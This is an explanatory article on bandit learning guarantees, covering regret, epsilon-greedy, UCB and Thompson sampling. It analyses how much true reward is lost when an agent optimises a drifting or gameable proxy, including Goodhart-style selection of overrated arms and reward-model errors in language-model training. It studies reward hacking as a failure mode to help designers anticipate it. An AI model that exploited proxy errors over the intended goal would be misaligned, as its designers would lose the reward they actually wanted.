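# Learning guarantees when an AI agent's reward is a drifting or gameable proxy

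## What does a learning guarantee for a bandit algorithm promise?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and learns about an option only by choosing it. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler facing a row of them, each with its own unknown payout rate, has to decide which to play next. William Thompson first studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the options are treatments and one must be chosen for each new patient. Many bandit algorithms now choose advertisements, headlines and search results on the web.

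*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version of the problem. An algorithm chooses among K options, called arms, over T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's probability distribution. The algorithm doesn't know the distributions, which never change, and it sees only the reward of the arm it picked. In one of the book's running examples, a news site shows each visitor one of several headlines. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so a headline's mean reward is its click probability.

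A bandit algorithm observes only the rewards of the arms it chooses, so the obvious strategy of playing whichever arm has done best so far can fail badly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two arms. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is the better arm. A greedy algorithm tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average reward. With probability 1/4, the better arm's first reward is 0. The algorithm then never plays that arm again, so it cannot discover its mistake, and it loses an average of 1/4 per round from then on.

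### Regret

Some instances simply pay more than others, so total reward is a poor score for an algorithm. Theorists use regret instead, the expected reward lost against a stated benchmark. In the basic problem the benchmark is an oracle that plays the best arm every time:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm, and $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean reward of the arm the algorithm picked in round $t$. An arm's gap, written $\Delta$, is $\mu^*$ minus that arm's mean reward. Regret is therefore the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times the number of times the algorithm played it.

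A site with 10,000 visitors has two headlines, with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5. Each time it shows the worse one, it loses 0.1 clicks on average, so always showing that headline loses 1,000 clicks. Flipping a coin for each visitor loses 500, and showing the worse headline 300 times before dropping it for good loses 30.

Always showing the worse headline and flipping a coin both have regret that grows in proportion to T, so the loss per round is the same in round one million as in round one. If regret grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret), the average loss per round goes to zero. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, call an algorithm with this property long-run average optimal, because its average reward converges to that of the oracle. A learning guarantee for a bandit algorithm is usually a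 proof that it has this property. An algorithm with sublinear regret can still have large losses over a long initial period, and can keep playing a bad arm occasionally forever.

### Three algorithms

Epsilon-greedy fixes the greedy strategy by forcing it to explore. In each round, with probability 1 − ε the algorithm plays the arm with the highest average observed reward, and with probability ε it picks an arm uniformly at random. It then updates the average of the arm it played.

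If ε is 0.1 in the headline example, the site explores in one round out of ten. Once the averages rank the better headline first, the site shows the worse one only in half of those exploratory rounds, and loses 0.1 clicks on average each time. The expected loss is then 0.005 clicks per round, or about 50 clicks over 10,000 visitors, plus whatever the site lost before the ranking settled. This is a good result compared with the 1,000 clicks the site would lose by always showing the worse headline, but the regret is still linear, because with a constant ε the site keeps exploring at the same rate and loses clicks in proportion to the number of visitors.

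The remedy is to explore less when the horizon is longer. Random exploration adds at most εT to the regret, but too little of it leaves the averages crude, which adds regret on the order of $\sqrt{KT/\varepsilon}$. Foster and Rakhlin balance the two terms and get an ε of order $(K/T)^{1/3}$ and regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. Letting ε fall like 1/t over the rounds can reduce regret to order log T. But Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, report that the designer then has to supply a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. Designers rarely know this gap in advance, and the paper reports that performance degrades quickly if the bound is not tight.

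Epsilon-greedy explores blindly, trying a hopeless arm as often as a promising one. UCB (upper confidence bound) instead directs exploration to arms that might still turn out to be best. The standard version, UCB1, plays each arm once. After that, in every round, it computes an index for each arm a,

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}}$$

and plays the arm with the highest index. The first term is the arm's average reward so far, and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has played it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the plays accumulate. With a horizon of 10,000 it is about 0.43 after 100 plays and just under 0.1 after 2,000. An arm can top the ranking because it has paid well or because the algorithm has hardly tried it.

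The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from the true mean. Slivkins shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's mean stays within one bonus of its observed average in every round. When this holds, UCB1 picks a worse arm only if that arm's index is at least as high as the best arm's index, which is at least $\mu^*$. The worse arm's index can exceed its own mean by at most two bonuses, so its gap is at most two bonuses. Since the bonus shrinks each time the arm is played, UCB1 can play an arm with gap Δ only about $8 \log T/\Delta^2$ times.

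Thompson sampling, the rule from the 1933 paper, gets its exploration from randomness in its beliefs. For rewards of 0 or 1 it starts by treating every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each arm. In each round it

1. draws one random value for each arm from its current belief about that arm's mean,
2. plays the arm with the highest draw,
3. updates its belief about that arm by Bayes' rule.

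An arm with few plays has a wide spread of plausible means, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is played again. As evidence builds up, the spread narrows and these extra plays stop. Thompson sampling thus plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. Agrawal and Goyal proved a logarithmic regret bound for the algorithm in 2012, nearly eighty years after Thompson's paper. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe its regret as essentially the same as UCB's.

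### How fast regret grows when rewards stay fixed

There are two standard rates for regret. The first describes how regret grows with the horizon T when the arms' means are fixed. Multiplying UCB1's cap on plays of a worse arm by that arm's gap Δ gives a regret of at most about 8 log T/Δ from that arm, so total regret is of order log T.

| Rule | Clicks lost in 10,000 rounds | Clicks lost in 1,000,000 rounds |
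|---|---|---|
| Always the worse headline | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1, once it has found the better headline | about 50 | about 5,000 |
| UCB1, guaranteed upper limit on expected regret | about 737 | about 1,105 |

At 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is barely better than no learning at all, though it is an upper limit and actual losses are often well below it. A smaller bonus, with the bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove for it, lowers the limit from 737 to about 410. At a million rounds, the limit is far below the loss without learning because it grows only logarithmically. Regret theorems mostly describe how regret grows, so one should be careful about reading them as forecasts for a particular horizon.

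No algorithm can keep its regret below order log T on every instance. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey gives a version for rewards of 0 or 1. The theorem applies to any algorithm that, on every instance, plays worse arms a number of times that grows more slowly than every power of T. This condition excludes an algorithm that always plays arm 1, which does well only when arm 1 is best. In the long run, each worse arm must add at least a constant times log T to the regret, and the constant depends on how hard it is to distinguish that arm's payouts from the best arm's. For click rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the constant is about 4.9, which gives about 45 lost clicks at 10,000 rounds. The theorem is asymptotic, so the 45 is only a guide.

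The logarithmic rate contains a factor of 1/Δ, so it becomes useless as the gap shrinks. The second rate, of order $\sqrt{KT}$, holds for any means, even ones chosen to depend on the horizon T. Slivkins derives it, up to a logarithm, by splitting the arms at some threshold gap. Arms below the threshold add at most the threshold times T to the regret, however often the algorithm plays them. Arms above it add at most about K log T divided by the threshold. Setting the threshold so that these two bounds are equal makes each of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$.

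The hardest gaps are around $\sqrt{K/T}$, which is too small to detect reliably within the horizon but large enough to add substantial regret. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that gap is about 0.014, and playing the wrong arm in every round gives a regret of about 141. Foster and Rakhlin prove that every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some instance, and note that a refined version of UCB removes the extra logarithmic factor from the regret bound.

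Both rates require rewards that are bounded, independent from round to round, and drawn from distributions that do not change. Both usually apply to expected regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi cite an analysis by Audibert and colleagues in which UCB's regret concentrates around its expectation, but the probability of regret proportional to the horizon falls only polynomially as the horizon grows.

### Static and dynamic regret

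When the means never change, "the best arm" has one meaning. When they do change, it has two. Static regret compares the algorithm with the single arm that would have been best over the whole horizon. Dynamic regret compares it with the arm that is best in each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a_t)\right]$$

where $\mu_t^*$ is the highest mean in round t. Suppose the two headlines swap click rates halfway through the 10,000 rounds. Either one, shown throughout, earns 5,500 clicks. An oracle that switches at the right moment earns 6,000. A site that sticks with one headline has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 500, and if the horizon and the swap date both double, so does the 500. As Besbes and colleagues point out, the distance between the two benchmarks can grow linearly with T, so a small static regret guarantees nothing against the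 dynamic one. Designers who expect change want the dynamic guarantee, and methods such as sliding windows, which discard old observations, aim at it.

### True reward and proxy reward

All of these theorems concern the reward that the algorithm records, which on the news site is a click. The publisher presumably wants something else, such as readers who finish the article and think it was worth their time, but the site mostly can't measure that. The true reward is the quantity the designers want to maximise. The proxy reward is the signal the algorithm observes and optimises instead. The proxy error is the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given arm in a given round.

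In Slivkins's table of applications, the reward for web design is the number of clicks, which a server can count. The reward for web search is "1 if the user is satisfied", which a search engine has to infer from behaviour.

If 0.6 and 0.5 are click rates, a regret bound limits the clicks lost, which is proxy regret. True regret counts the satisfied readers lost, and the best arm by that measure may be different. The bound applies to true regret only with a further assumption about how the proxy error behaves.

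The proxy's error may be fixed. Suppose that in every round, a teasing headline draws clicks from 60% of visitors and satisfies 40%, while a plain one draws clicks from 50% and satisfies 48%. The errors are then 0.20 and 0.02, and they depend only on the arm.

The proxy error may drift without anyone intending it. For example, a redesign might move the headlines closer to the reader's thumb, which increases accidental taps and therefore the proxy error. Readers' tastes can also drift, which changes the true reward, and the proxy may or may not change with it.

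Other people may manipulate the reward. A rival could run bots that click on the site's dullest headlines. When there is a person behind each arm, those people can manipulate the reward too. For example, writers whose pay depends on traffic have an incentive to learn what gets clicked.

The learner itself may also cause the change. If the algorithm shows teasing headlines for months, readers may form a habit of clicking on them or grow tired of them. Either way, today's click rate depends on what the algorithm showed last month, which the basic model rules out. These categories overlap. A writer who sharpens a teaser because the algorithm has been promoting teasers is both manipulating the proxy and responding to the learner.

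### Oblivious and adaptive environments

Bandit theory classifies environments by whether they respond to the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round. The environment is oblivious if he sets all the payouts without regard to how the gambler plays, and adaptive (they say "non-oblivious") if he adjusts them in response to the gambler's play. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) formalizes this by defining the loss in round t as a function of all the learner's choices up to and including round t. The environment is oblivious if only the current choice affects the loss, and adaptive if earlier choices may affect it too.

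An oblivious environment can still be hostile. UCB1 makes no random choices except to break ties, so an owner who knows the algorithm can simulate its moves in advance and write the worst schedule for it. For any deterministic rule, some schedule forces a static regret of at least half the horizon. Exp3 defends against this by drawing its arm at random, favouring arms with low estimated losses. Its expected static regret stays below $\sqrt{2TK \ln K}$ on every oblivious schedule, which is about 167 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

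Ordinary regret compares an algorithm's total reward with what another arm would have earned under the rewards that appeared while the algorithm was playing. This comparison is fair in an oblivious environment, but in an adaptive one, playing the other arm throughout would have produced different rewards. Arora and colleagues give an example in which the environment always responds to a certain action by assigning the maximum loss to every arm on the next round. An algorithm that plays this action forever does as badly as possible, yet its regret stays constant because every other arm appears just as bad. Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which compares the algorithm with what a fixed course of action would have earned had the environment reacted to it.

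A fixed proxy error is oblivious in this sense, as are drift with outside causes and bots that follow a script. A rival who watches which headline the site is favouring and redirects the bots accordingly is adaptive, as are writers who respond to what the algorithm promotes and readers whose habits it has shaped.

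## How much true reward is lost when the proxy has a fixed error?

If the proxy error depends only on the arm and never changes, the algorithm faces an ordinary bandit problem, and every guarantee of the basic model holds for the proxy reward. The consequences for the true reward follow from a few lines of algebra.

Let $\mu(a)$ be the true mean reward of arm $a$ and $e(a)$ its proxy error, so that its mean proxy reward is $\mu(a) + e(a)$. Let $a^*$ be the arm with the highest true mean. The true reward lost by playing $a$ instead of $a^*$ is

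$$\mu(a^*) - \mu(a) = \big[\mu(a^*) + e(a^*) - \mu(a) - e(a)\big] + \big[e(a) - e(a^*)\big]$$

The first bracket is the amount by which $a$ falls short of $a^*$ on the proxy. Proxy regret counts the shortfall from whichever arm has the highest proxy mean, and that is at least as large. Adding up over the rounds gives

$$R_{\text{true}}(T) \le R_{\text{proxy}}(T) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(e(a_t) - e(a^*)\big)\right]$$

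True regret is at most proxy regret plus the sum, over all rounds, of the chosen arm's error minus the truly best arm's error. The derivation doesn't depend on how the arms are chosen, so the inequality holds for any algorithm, including epsilon-greedy and UCB.

If the error is the same for every arm, the sum is zero. For example, if a page layout adds five accidental taps per hundred visitors to every headline, all the click rates rise by 0.05. The gaps between headlines don't change, so the proxy guarantee holds unchanged for the true reward.

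If the proxy's error is at most $e$ in either direction, it adds at most $2e$ to the loss in each round. The worst case occurs when the proxy scores the truly best arm $e$ too low and a rival $e$ too high. With $e = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, the extra loss is at most 200. This bound grows linearly with the number of rounds $T$, so the average loss per round may level off at up to $2e$ instead of going to zero.

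### When the proxy reverses the ranking

Suppose two arms have true means of 0.7 and 0.6 and proxy means of 0.7 and 0.75. The proxy matches the true mean of the better arm but overrates the worse one by 0.15. A learner that maximises the proxy settles on the worse arm and loses 0.1 of true reward per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

| Rule, over 10,000 rounds | Proxy regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|
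| Always the truly better arm | 500 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 250 | 500 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1, once it has settled | 25 | 950 |
| Always the truly worse arm | 0 | 1,000 |

In this example, every improvement on the proxy makes the true result worse. Epsilon-greedy does slightly better than perfect proxy play only because its random exploration sometimes picks the truly better arm. A stronger proxy guarantee doesn't help. Over a million rounds, UCB1's guarantee limits plays of the arm with the lower proxy mean to about 44,000. That arm is the truly better one, so the guarantee implies a true regret of at least about 95,600. Choosing arms by coin flip would give a regret of 50,000.

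The ranking reverses when two arms' errors differ by more than the true gap between the arms. Here the errors differ by 0.15 and the true gap is 0.1. In the earlier headline example, the errors differ by 0.18 and the true gap is 0.08, so that proxy also ranks the wrong headline first.

Large errors can also be harmless. Suppose two arms have true means of 0.9 and 0.3 and proxy means of 0.6 and 0.5. The largest error is 0.3, so the $2e$ bound allows a loss of 0.6 per round, the same as always playing the worse arm. But the better arm still has the higher proxy mean, so a learner with sublinear proxy regret plays the worse arm in a vanishing fraction of rounds. The error term in the inequality grows only in those rounds. Each one adds 0.1 to proxy regret and 0.6 to true regret, so true regret is six times proxy regret and also sublinear.

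### A penalty that was the same for every arm

An error that is the same for every arm cancels because a bandit algorithm responds only to differences between arms. A deliberate penalty in the reward also cancels if it doesn't depend on the choice. This happened in a simulation of content moderation in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026). In the simulation, 240 learning agents on a network of six communities post harmless, productive or dangerous content, and a regulator punishes what an error-prone classifier labels dangerous. The regulator can punish flagged users more heavily if they are "bridges" who connect separate communities. An epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 picks the multiplier for this extra punishment from six levels between 1.0 and 2.0.

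The rule's reward subtracts the share of bridge users whom the classifier wrongly flags, and twice the share who are actively dangerous. The first term has no effect on which of the six levels the regulator chooses, although it was meant to make the regulator ease off when false alarms are common. The number of wrong flags depends only on the classifier. The multiplier affects only what happens to users after they are flagged, which the reward leaves out, so the term lowers the expected reward of all six levels equally.

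The multiplier settled at an average of about 1.5 under all four kinds of classifier noise. Under the kind with the most false alarms, running the simulation four times as long gave the same figure. The six multiplier levels average exactly 1.5, so a regulator choosing among them at random would produce the same result. Perhaps the rewards differed too little for the rule to rank the levels. Itkin attributes the result to the rule responding only to the benefit of heavier punishment, but that would push the multiplier towards 2.0.

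The measured harm was small. Under heavy false alarms, a loss that adds up missed danger, wrongful suppression and the burden of enforcement was 0.091 for the learning regulator and 0.087 for a fixed multiplier of 1.0. Itkin treats gaps of this size as indicating direction only. The proposed fix includes the burden of enforcement in the reward, partly by weighting wrong flags by the share of users punished. That share barely changed with the multiplier in these simulations, so the fix might not have made much difference. The simulation illustrates the design mistake clearly but provides only weak evidence of how much harm it does.

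### Why a good search finds overrated arms

Selecting from many arms makes a reversed ranking likely, whereas with two arms it would be bad luck. Suppose a site has 1,000 headlines whose click rates equal their satisfaction rates, spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. One more headline has its link where readers expect a button for closing an advertisement, so 90% of visitors click it but only 5% are satisfied.

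An editor who tests 20 of the 1,001 headlines at random and keeps the best has a 2% chance of including the faulty one. Otherwise the editor ends up with a headline at about 0.59, very close to the best available. A site that runs UCB1 for long enough does worse than the editor because it tries every headline, finds the faulty one and shows it to nearly everybody, losing about 0.55 per visitor.

More data cannot correct a fixed proxy error. UCB's analysis relies on further plays lowering the average of an arm that looked good because of a few lucky draws. A fixed error is part of the arm's mean proxy reward, so with more plays the average converges to a value that includes the error.

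The faulty headline is an extreme case, but the same effect appears when errors are normally distributed. Suppose the arms' true values and errors are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Because true values and errors have the same spread, half of any arm's proxy score is error on average. Among 100 arms, the highest proxy score averages about 3.55, and the arm with that score is truly worth about 1.77 on average.

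| Number of arms | Highest proxy score | True value of that arm | True value of the truly best arm | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

A wider search leaves the learner further from the best arm, but the chosen arm's true value still rises from 1.77 to 2.72. The $2e$ bound is very loose here. The largest error among 100 such arms is around 2.7, so the bound allows a loss of more than 5 per round, while the typical loss is 0.73.

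Whether a wider search keeps raising the average true value depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the average true value of options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. They assume that errors are independent of true values. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls faster than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value also rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, as with a power law, and true values have sufficiently lighter tails, the average true value falls back to that of an option picked at random.

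The two cases differ because a very high score most likely comes from a good arm with a fairly large error when errors are normal, but from an ordinary arm with one enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all of the table's 3.85 advantage of the best of 10,000 arms over an average arm would eventually be lost.

The independence assumption matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues construct a proxy whose errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Options with true values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in that middle range, because only they have errors. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because options near the top of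 the range can reach a given score with a smaller error. With either limit, the true value levels off as selection continues.

They also examined two reward models, which are learned scorers used to train language models. Scores on sampled text looked roughly normal, which they take as a sign that the errors are light-tailed, though one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They doubt that the errors are independent of true quality. The standard bandit model confines rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a few arms with errors close to 1 are enough to cause the same problem, as the faulty headline does. It is a separate question whether optimising the proxy less hard, through penalties or early stopping, helps.

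### Learners that extrapolate between arms

A site with a million possible headlines cannot try each one. Linear bandit algorithms describe each arm, here a headline, with $d$ numerical features, such as length or topic, and assume that its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner then estimates $d$ weights instead of a million means. LinUCB and OFUL, versions of UCB for this setting, have regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ regardless of the number of arms.

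In practice the weighted sum is only an approximation, and a model that is off by up to $e$ is called misspecified. Unlike with a proxy, the learner observes the true reward, and the error is in the formula it uses to predict the rewards of arms it hasn't tried. The results are still relevant to proxies because they show how much reward a learner loses when it relies on predictions with an error of size $e$.

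*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ on every exactly linear problem has linear regret on some problem in which only one arm departs from the linear formula. The proof starts with a linear problem that has about $\sqrt{T}$ inferior arms. To keep its regret low, the algorithm can play these arms only about $\sqrt{T}$ times in total, so at least one of them gets just a handful of plays. If that arm's mean is then raised until it is the best, the algorithm will probably still play it too rarely to detect the change. The algorithm is efficient on linear problems because it relies on the formula for arms it has hardly tried, so it can fail when the formula is wrong about one of them.

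Their remedy is to test the formula on a few arms first and switch to ordinary UCB if it fits badly. This works when the misfit is spread over many arms, but a test on a few arms would usually miss a single bad one. The remedy doesn't help a learner with a faulty proxy. Ordinary UCB would only estimate the proxy means more accurately, and tests on proxy rewards alone can't show which arms the proxy overrates.

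Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out the price when every arm is within $e$ of the formula. Up to logarithms, their algorithm's regret is of order

$$\sqrt{dT} + e\sqrt{d}\,T$$

and they show that this is the best possible when the number of arms is comparable to the horizon. With 100 features, an error of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The $2e$ bound for a learner that can measure the proxy mean of every arm gives 200.

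The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ comes from extrapolation. Their algorithm measures a small, carefully chosen set of arms, fits the weights by least squares and predicts the rewards of the rest. The errors on the measured arms can add up in the prediction for another arm, and the choice of arms limits this magnification to about $\sqrt{2d}$. Avoiding it altogether can require trying almost every arm. Suppose one arm has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. In a space with enough dimensions, the arms can have feature vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. Whichever arm is the good one, some set of weights then predicts 1 for it and almost 0 for the rest. The formula fits to within $e$ but doesn't help the learner find the good arm, so the learner has to try half the arms on average.

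With an error of 0.1 and a million arms, about 11,000 features are enough for this construction. The construction is a worst case, and Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, point out that it relies on uninformative features. Lattimore and colleagues also note that the magnification disappears in ordinary prediction, where success means a low average error over cases like those in the training data. But a bandit algorithm searches for the arm with the highest prediction, so its result depends on the error at that arm.

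*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) gives essentially the same bound without requiring $e$ to be known in advance, in a setting where the available arms and the information about each visitor change from round to round. The loss is still proportional to T, but it depends on an average error instead of the uniform error. This average is the root mean square, over rounds, of the largest error among the arms available in that round. If the model is off by 0.5 for one visitor in a hundred and exact for the others, the uniform error is 0.5 and the average is 0.05.

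The loss of true reward stops being proportional to the horizon T only if the proxy's error shrinks as T grows. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, use this fact to simplify a problem in which the available arms drift over time. Treating the arms as fixed introduces a bias, but they delay the feedback to the learner to make the bias fall faster than 1/T, so its sum over all rounds goes to zero as T grows.

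Other results require only that the best arm still rank first despite the error. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two arms whose true means are 20 and 18. The model has a single feature, with values 3 and 1, and a single weight to learn. No weight fits both arms, and the best compromise is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap between them. But any weight the data can produce is positive, so the first arm's estimate is always three times the second's, and the learner picks the right arm. They prove that epsilon-greedy with suitably declining exploration and LinUCB, both unmodified, have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ whenever the best arm ranks first in the fitted model, regardless of how often the learner has sampled each arm. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) proves sublinear regret for LinUCB under a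 related condition, in which the gap between an arm and the best arm limits the model's error on that arm. The model therefore has to be accurate for arms that are nearly as good as the best, but may be poor for the others.

Designers would like to rely on such conditions, but checking them requires knowing which arm is truly best.

### Is a small uniform error realistic?

A common objection to the $2e$ bound is that we can't assume the proxy's error is small everywhere, because proxies usually fail by breaking down completely in some region. In an often-told story, colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead snakes, and people began to breed snakes. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of progress while hunters were bringing in wild ones, but it stopped being useful once people farmed them. To cover the farmed snakes, $e$ would have to be about as large as the bounty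 itself, so the bound would still hold but be too loose to be useful.

The inequality requires much less than a uniform error bound, because it contains only the errors for the arm the learner plays and the truly best arm. The proxy can underrate every other arm by any amount. Designers who are unsure about some region can therefore score it low on purpose, which does no harm unless the best arm is in that region.

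The derivation also works with any other arm as the benchmark in place of $a^*$. Suppose the publisher has surveyed readers about one ordinary headline and knows its proxy error. Then the learner's loss relative to that headline is at most the proxy regret plus the sum, over rounds, of the chosen arm's error minus the known error. This guarantees only that the learner does about as well as a decent headline, but it requires no knowledge of the best one.

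The remaining error is that of the arms the learner chooses, and here the objection mostly holds. The learner favours high proxy rewards, so it tends to choose the arms that the proxy overrates most. A small average error doesn't prevent this. Across the 1,001 headlines, the average error is below 0.001, but the learner still loses 0.55 per visitor. The designers would need to bound the error of arms they cannot identify until the learner has chosen them. If the error is fixed, they can at least wait until the learner has settled and then check a handful of arms. The snake farms were harder to check for, because they did not exist until the officials offered the bounty.

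## Can epsilon-greedy and UCB follow a reward that changes?

Suppose now that the proxy is accurate, so the learner observes the true reward, but the arms' reward distributions change over time. For example, a headline that satisfied readers in March may bore them by June. In the simplest model, the distributions change abruptly at rounds called breakpoints and stay fixed in between. Regret here means dynamic regret.

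Epsilon-greedy and UCB1 both rely on the average of all the rewards an arm has produced, and the more often the arm has been played, the more slowly this average responds to a change. Suppose a headline has a click rate of 0.6 for 5,000 showings and then drops to 0.4, while its rival stays at 0.5. The headline's average falls to 0.5 only after another 5,000 showings. If it had run for 50,000 showings before the drop, it would take another 50,000. Because the delay is proportional to the time before the change, the loss can be proportional to the horizon.

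Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, prove that a single breakpoint is enough to give several standard algorithms linear regret. Their examples use noiseless rewards, so unlucky sampling doesn't explain the regret.

Their warm-up case is explore-then-commit, which tries each arm m times and then always plays the arm with the highest average. It is cruder than epsilon-greedy, but Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, name the two as particularly common on recommendation platforms, partly because they are easy to build. In the example, one arm gives a reward of 1 during the trials and the others give 0. As soon as the algorithm commits to that arm, its reward drops to 0 and another arm's rises to 1. With K arms and T rounds, the algorithm loses (K − 1)m during the trials and, because it has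 stopped exploring, T − Km afterwards, for a total of T − m. Since the trials have to fit within the T rounds, this is at least (1 − 1/K)T. With two arms, 100 trials of each and 10,000 rounds, the loss is 9,900.

### More exploration doesn't rescue epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy can fail to recover from a change in reward even though it never stops exploring. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every constant ε, there is a problem with at most one breakpoint on which its regret is at least T/8. In their example, arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives 0 until about halfway through and 1 from then on, and any other arms always give 0. The proof tracks the rewards observed from arm 2.

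1. Before the change, arm 1 has the highest average, so the learner plays arm 2 only when it explores. This happens with probability ε/K per round, and each play adds a zero to arm 2's record.
2. After the change, each play adds a one. If the record holds B zeros and y ones, the average is y/(B + y), which stays below 0.5 until there are as many ones as zeros.
3. Until then arm 1 still looks better, so the ones also arrive only through exploration, at the same rate of ε/K per round.
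4. The two halves are about equally long, so the number of exploratory plays has the same distribution in each. By symmetry, the ones fail to outnumber the zeros with probability at least 1/2.

Therefore, with probability at least 1/2, the learner spends every non-exploratory round of the second half on the wrong arm and loses 0.5 each time. If N is the length of each half, the expected loss from these rounds is at least (1 − ε)N/4. Exploration directly adds a loss that grows with ε, and the total expected loss is always at least T/8.

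With a larger ε, the agent collects new evidence faster after the reward changes, but it also collects more zeros before the change, and the two effects cancel. Shrinking ε over time slows adaptation further, because the agent collects the zeros faster than the later rewards that have to outweigh them.

### The example in numbers

Take two arms, 10,000 rounds, a change after round 5,000 and ε = 0.1. The learner explores arm 2 in one round out of twenty, so it collects about 250 zeros before the change, at a cost of 125. It then needs about 250 ones. At one in twenty rounds these take about 5,000 rounds, which is all that remain. It plays arm 1 in 95% of those rounds and loses 0.5 each time, or 2,375 in total. The full loss is about 2,500. (In roughly half of runs luck brings the switch forward by a few hundred rounds, so the exact average is nearer 2,430.)

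A common remedy is to update each estimate with a constant step. After playing an arm, the learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the new reward:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.1 \times (\text{reward} - \text{old estimate})$$

Each new reward gets a weight of 0.1, and the weight of every older reward shrinks by a tenth. A plain average gives the nth reward a weight of 1/n, so after 250 plays a new reward barely changes the average.

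With the constant step, the number of earlier zeros no longer matters. Arm 2's estimate is 0 at the change and $1 - 0.9^n$ after n plays that each give a reward of 1, so it passes 0.5 at the seventh play, reaching 0.52. Seven exploratory plays take about 140 rounds. The learner loses 125 before the change, about 67 while it waits for the seven plays, and about 121 from exploring arm 1 afterwards, or roughly 310 in all. Even a learner that switched instantly would lose 250 of this by exploring at a constant rate.

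| Estimate of each arm | Plays of arm 2 needed after the change | Rounds until the switch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all rewards | about 250 | about 5,000 | about 2,500 |
| Constant step of 0.01 | 69 | about 1,380 | about 870 |
| Constant step of 0.1 | 7 | about 140 | about 310 |

The example makes large steps look better than they are because its rewards have no noise. With noisy rewards, an estimate with a step of 0.1 is never more reliable than a plain average of 19 observations. If two headlines have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.11, which is larger than the gap between them, so the learner keeps confusing the two however long it runs. A step of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.035 but reacts ten times more slowly.

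With a constant step, the learner also discounts an arm's old rewards only when it plays that arm. An untried arm keeps its old estimate, so a constant step would be useless here without exploration. The learner would switch to arm 2 just as quickly if the arm were still worthless and only the measure had changed, and switching would then be a mistake.

### One unlucky round can trap UCB

UCB1 handles this example well. By the time of the change, it has played arm 2 only about 59 times, so the arm still has a bonus of about 0.56. UCB1 tries arm 2 again roughly 400 rounds later and receives a reward of 1. This reward raises the arm's average by more than the extra play lowers its bonus, so UCB1 keeps playing arm 2 from then on. The total loss is about 230, less than epsilon-greedy's with a constant step.

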